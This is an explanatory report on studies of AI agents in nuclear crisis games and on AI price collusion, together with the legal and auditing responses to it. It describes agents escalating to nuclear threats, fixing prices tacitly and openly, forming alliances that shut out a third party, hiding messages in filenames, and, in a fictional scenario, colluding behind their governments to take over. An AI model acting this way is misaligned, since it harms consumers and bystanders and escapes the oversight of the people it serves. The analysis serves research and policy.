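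The models' threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose effects Payne could observe. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which have limited targets, in 95 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

In Payne's games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one, mainly because it became far more aggressive. The deadlines resemble the known last round in Chupilkin's games, and the results suggest that agreements with a fixed end date may become dangerous as that date approaches. However, the games with deadlines also used different crisis stories, which may explain part of the change.

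Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility can speed up escalation. Two copies of Claude, which had high mutual credibility, reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. But the other pairs of copies do not fit this pattern. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were also credible to each other, yet they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. Two copies of Gemini, which had low credibility, reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Each pair played only one game, and the differences may be due more to the models than to credibility.

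The rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made them more severe, which the other side could not tell was accidental. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that no accident ever made an action milder, and that accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

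The accidents show how a false alarm could grow. In several games, Claude reasoned that its opponent might mistake an accident for deliberate escalation, and that this could provide cover for further nuclear threats. An agreement that relies on agents to report their own mistakes would work poorly if an agent reasoned this way.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less use of nuclear weapons than Payne did. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, in many versions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but to threaten their use 8 to 22 per cent of the time. These were single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent and no territory to win, which may explain much of the difference.

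The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, the model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. In 24 per cent of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. A rival that tested such a model only once would have a poor idea of what it would do in a real crisis.

Some of the scenarios asked whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement. The models differed widely, with GLM refusing 72 per cent of the time and ERNIE cooperating 59 per cent. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options and propose something else. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A forced choice between cooperating and refusing may therefore make models look less willing to reach agreements than they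 are.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models provide evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave in a crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because their training texts cover threats and resolve much more than backing down. In public statements, governments also tend to exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

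This objection matters less when the question is how AI agents will treat one another. But a model may draw on different texts when it plays a Cold War leader than when it negotiates over computing time, so a high rate of nuclear threats in Payne's games does not mean that the same model would threaten a supplier.

Payne's models could announce intentions but could not sign a binding agreement, so the games don't show whether such an agreement would have calmed the crises or made them worse. A direct test would add a treaty to some of the games, with automatic retaliation in one version and retaliation only after human approval in another, and keep the accidents in both. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans a related test, in which DiGiovanni proposes to place models in negotiations, including some based on Payne's simulation, and see whether they make irreversible commitments without considering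 safer ones.

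## When do AI systems cooperate at other people's expense?

An agreement can harm people outside it even when all the parties keep it. Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, which each buys wholesale for €10. Each shop's agent sets a price in whole euros every morning. A hundred buyers a day go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match.

If both shops charge €20, each sells 50 kettles and makes €500 a day. If A's agent cuts its price to €19, A gets all 100 buyers and makes €900 that day. But B's agent responds to any cut by dropping to €11 permanently, and A's agent then has to match it, so each shop makes only €50 a day from then on. If each day has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, trading lasts five days on average, so A can expect 5 × €500 = €2,500 from staying at €20 and €900 + 4 × €50 = €1,100 from the cut. Both agents therefore keep their prices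 at €20.

The buyers pay €2,000 a day for kettles that would cost them €1,100 if the shops competed. The shops gain the €900 difference.

The two delivery firms kept swapping good traffic data for the same reason. The other arrangements that supported cooperation would also work for the shops. A contract could make a shop pay compensation for undercutting, and a mediator could charge customers €20 if both shops delegate to it and €11 if only one does. Faster software also reduces the gain from undercutting. If B's agent checks prices every minute, A's cut wins extra customers for a minute instead of a day.

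### Who agrees, and who gains

Collusion is explicit if the sellers tell each other what they will charge. It is tacit if each keeps its price high only because it expects its rivals to respond to a price cut by cutting theirs, which requires no messages. The buyers pay €20 either way, but tacit collusion is much harder to prove or punish. It can also involve more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

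The kettle shops' agents serve their operators at the customers' expense, but agents can also collude against their own operators. Suppose a pharmacy's agent and a courier's agent rate each other after every delivery, and each company keeps its agent only if the ratings are high. The agents could give each other five stars even when the medicine arrived warm. Both companies would want to stop that, whereas a shop may be content with an agent that keeps prices high.

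### Pricing software before and after language models

In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had copies of a simple trial-and-error learning program, Q-learning, set prices against each other. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, but they still learned to charge more than competing sellers would, to punish a price cut, and then to return to the high price.

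It was not clear that this would happen in real markets. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. Other researchers argued that the high prices could arise just because the programs had not experimented enough. Fortune describes a similar effect among simulated trading programs, which gave up any strategy that had once gone badly. As a result, they all traded cautiously and profited from it.

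Some evidence does come from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Language models can set prices without special training. Fish and colleagues told two agents to maximise long-term profit and said nothing about how to treat a competitor. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Prices were lower, but still above that level, when the instructions mentioned that a price cut could increase sales. The result also held with GPT-5.2, which is much more capable than the models in the original experiments.

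To find out why, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about avoiding a price war was part of the cause, as it was for the kettle shops.

### Sellers that can talk to each other

Anthropic tested explicit collusion in its August 2026 study of groups of agents. It put three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs in a pricing game and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

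Anthropic does not report which models played this game, how often they coordinated prices, or whether their instructions told them to avoid it. The experiment therefore shows how quickly collusion can start, but not how common it is. Matching prices by themselves are also weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would match prices under fierce competition too. A price well above cost would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not give the prices.

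Other tests have produced similar behaviour. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes one by Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending machine next to rivals' machines. It proposed common prices to the rival agents and later congratulated itself on the result. According to Futurism, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and Claude steered the other members of its cartel towards expensive suppliers. In the simulated auctions of *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to fix prices.

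*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) reports how often AI agents colluded on prices in a small number of games. In each game, three agents that could message one another sold an identical product, which cost each of them 10. The game lasted ten rounds, and the agent with the lowest price won each round. The researchers counted a game as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more.

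The agents colluded in one of five games with basic instructions. They colluded in none of five when the instructions also recommended valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when the instructions added a patient, reward-seeking personality to that advice. With so few games, a gap as large as the one between none and three would arise by chance about one time in six. The study is stronger evidence that collusion varies between games run under the same conditions than that a particular personality causes it.

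Huang and colleagues also studied an alliance over computing time. Agents A, B and C, queued in that order, each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. Only 20 hours were cheap enough for an agent to afford its whole job, which was enough for two jobs. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. A did this in four of six trials, always for C, and in some of them it wrote that it was creating an ally. When the move was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours, so B could not finish. When each move cost $80, the alliance usually ended once A had completed its job.

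### Deals over the heads of the people they serve

The shops' agents at least served the shops. It would be more worrying if two rival AI systems, each working for a different government, made a bargain that served neither government. This could happen if both systems had goals that their developers did not intend. Suppose each system values continued obedience at 10 points, a successful joint takeover at 40, and discovery and shutdown at 0. Each system then does better by attempting the takeover than by obeying if the attempt has more than a one in four chance of success.

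*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional scenario that has two endings. In one, the United States and China use their AI systems to negotiate what looks like a peace treaty but is really a compromise between the two systems. The resulting system, Consensus-1, inherits the distorted goals of both and later kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the United States offers China's misaligned system some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. That deal also bypasses the people the Chinese system was meant to serve, although it turns out well for most of humanity.

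A story cannot show that such a deal is likely, but it does make the necessary assumptions easier to see:

- Both systems have lasting goals of their own, and neither developer has found this out.
- Both would gain more from dividing control between them than from staying loyal or fighting.
- Each can tell whether the other will keep its side of the bargain.
- Both governments let their systems negotiate and carry out the result without understanding it.

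Kokotajlo and colleagues support the first assumption by arguing that a company can train a model to follow written principles but cannot check whether the training worked. A sceptic can reply that failing to instil the right goals might just make a system unreliable, without giving it long-term ambitions. Two developers would also have to make such a mistake at about the same time.

The third assumption is at least as doubtful, because each system would have to worry that the other was only pretending to go along. A government could increase that worry by rewarding a system that exposed a plot. If the reward were worth 30 points, a system would do better to join the plot than to report it only if the plot had more than a 75 per cent chance of success. The offer would work only if the system believed that the government would keep its promise.

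People who take the danger seriously can answer that AI systems may learn to understand each other before people understand them. Some coordination is also possible without deep trust. Anderson describes how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used filenames as a hidden message board, although they were copies of one model and had no rival government to betray. Even if the full scenario is unlikely, it seems a reason to limit what AI negotiators can sign or carry out alone.

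### Would different models break up a cartel?

If similar agents collude easily, one remedy would be for rivals to use different agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which differences between agents affect collusion. Their agents ran on versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and could see past prices but not talk to each other. "Patient" agents had instructions to value future profits.

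| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one of which cannot see the other's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
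| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, information and type of program weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly did. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

Using models from different companies does not reliably help either. Lee put four sellers in each market and gave them small, cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each unit cost 1.00 to supply. Competing sellers would charge about 1.33, and a single owner of all four would charge about 2.05. If three sellers charged 2.05, the fourth could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period by cutting its price to 1.50.

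Lee measured collusion by how much of the possible extra profit the sellers captured:

collusion = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Markets with four Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit, those with four Gemini sellers 72 per cent and those with four DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. Markets with four GPT sellers captured none, but buyers did not benefit, because GPT's prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

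On average, mixed markets were about as collusive as markets where every seller used the same model. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. Adding Gemini tended to increase collusion, because it opened with a high price that others could follow, while adding Claude tended to reduce it. Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in the mixed markets because they priced slightly below it. An investigator who focused on the seller that led prices up might therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

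How an operator sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full record of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and occasionally updated their strategy moved towards competitive prices when they played against copies of themselves. Checking only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

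The choice of models is limited. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the global market for AI agents at more than 84 per cent. If four rival shops all choose from those three suppliers, at least two shops will use the same one.

Mixing models can also disrupt good coordination as easily as bad. The driving models that blocked an ambulance by yielding to opposite sides were different from each other too.

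### Telling agents not to collude, and reading their records

An easier remedy is to tell agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini this instruction, two patient agents went from charging 57 per cent above the competitive price to 29 per cent below it, which barely covered their costs. However, Huang and colleagues found that warnings often failed when agents still gained from exploitation. Lee cites another 2026 experiment in which banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

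Even a reliable instruction works only if the operator adds it, and a shop that profits from high prices has no reason to do so. A broad ban could also stop useful cooperation. For example, a delivery firm's agent might refuse to swap traffic data with another firm because the two compete.

Readable records of negotiations make it easier to tell harmful cooperation from harmless cooperation. For example, a message proposing a minimum price looks very different from one proposing a common format for traffic reports. But message records don't help detect tacit collusion, where there may be nothing to read except a series of prices. Agents might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text. *Colosseum* (2026) therefore proposes a method for auditing groups of agents that examines their messages and actions together.

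If the kettle shops could see each other's instructions and sales, each would spot a price cut sooner and punish it more reliably. Keppo and colleagues' agents colluded much less when one could not see the other's past prices. Disclosure that helps partners trust each other can therefore also help competitors fix prices. Records of what competitors' agents charge and plan should go to an independent overseer, not to the competitors.

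### What competition law can reach

American competition law forbids competitors to agree on prices, whether or not they use software to do it. Glad, who heads criminal competition enforcement at the US Justice Department, set out the department's view in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. The department holds that a person who knowingly relies on a system to do what would be illegal to do directly can still have the necessary intent, even if an AI agent does the coordinating. Glad added that software leaves more evidence than a secret meeting, because every automated bid and every query to a model can leave a record.

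The department's case against RealPage shows how a remedy can target the harmful part of an arrangement. RealPage makes software that recommends rents to landlords, and the department objected to its use of competitors' private data. Under a 2025 settlement, RealPage may use only rental data that is at least twelve months old and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor checks its compliance. Landlords can still use the software, but it can no longer show them their rivals' current rents. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal court has let a group of states pursue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords.

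The law is much weaker against tacit collusion, because prosecutors have to show an agreement. Two shops that separately tell their agents to maximise profit may never have made an agreement, even if their agents keep prices at €20 for years. Judges have disagreed about when competitors' use of the same pricing software amounts to an agreement. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that the courts have not yet tested criminal law on pricing algorithms.

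Under competition law, whether an agreement is acceptable depends mainly on its subject. An agreement among competitors on prices is illegal whatever reasons they give. This rule works for ordinary goods such as kettles, but it is little help in judging agreements between agents to divide up computing time or trade favourable ratings.

### Testing an agreement for harm to outsiders

A more general approach is to look at what happens to people who did not take part. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion by the harm that agents' joint actions do to other agents or outside parties. The definition does not require a secret agreement or an intention to harm, so it also covers tacit collusion. An auditor can estimate the harm as *Colosseum* suggests, by asking what would have happened if some of the agents had acted differently. In the kettle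 shop example, buyers would have paid €900 a day less.

Harm to an outsider is not enough to condemn an agreement, though. If a café's agent finds a better printing firm, the old printer loses business, but nobody would call that collusion. The alliance over computing time is a harder case. If nobody had jumped the queue, all three agents would have finished their first stages, using 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and none could have afforded the second stage. The alliance cost B the $500 reward for its first stage, but it let A and C complete two whole jobs when otherwise none would have been completed.

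One test is whether the parties would still gain if they had to compensate the outsiders. The kettle shops fail because they gain €900 a day and their customers lose €900, so nothing would remain after compensation. The delivery firms' exchange of traffic data passes because it makes deliveries faster without taking anything from anyone. A and C would pass if completing two jobs was worth more to them than the $500 that B lost. They could then pay B for its place in the queue, and B would have no reason to object.

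In real markets, an auditor would have to estimate what the sellers would have charged if they had competed. This is difficult if their costs are private, and the sellers would also have good reason to overstate them.

Safety agreements between AI companies are even harder to judge. If several companies delay new models, customers wait longer and may pay more, but the public may avoid an accident whose likelihood nobody can measure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether competition law should treat such coordination as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about such collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

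The terms of an agreement can help show its purpose. If companies agree that no model may go on sale until it has passed a published safety test, they can still compete to pass first and to charge less. If they agree on a common release date or a minimum price, a company whose model is already safe must still wait or charge at least the minimum, which harms its customers without protecting anyone.
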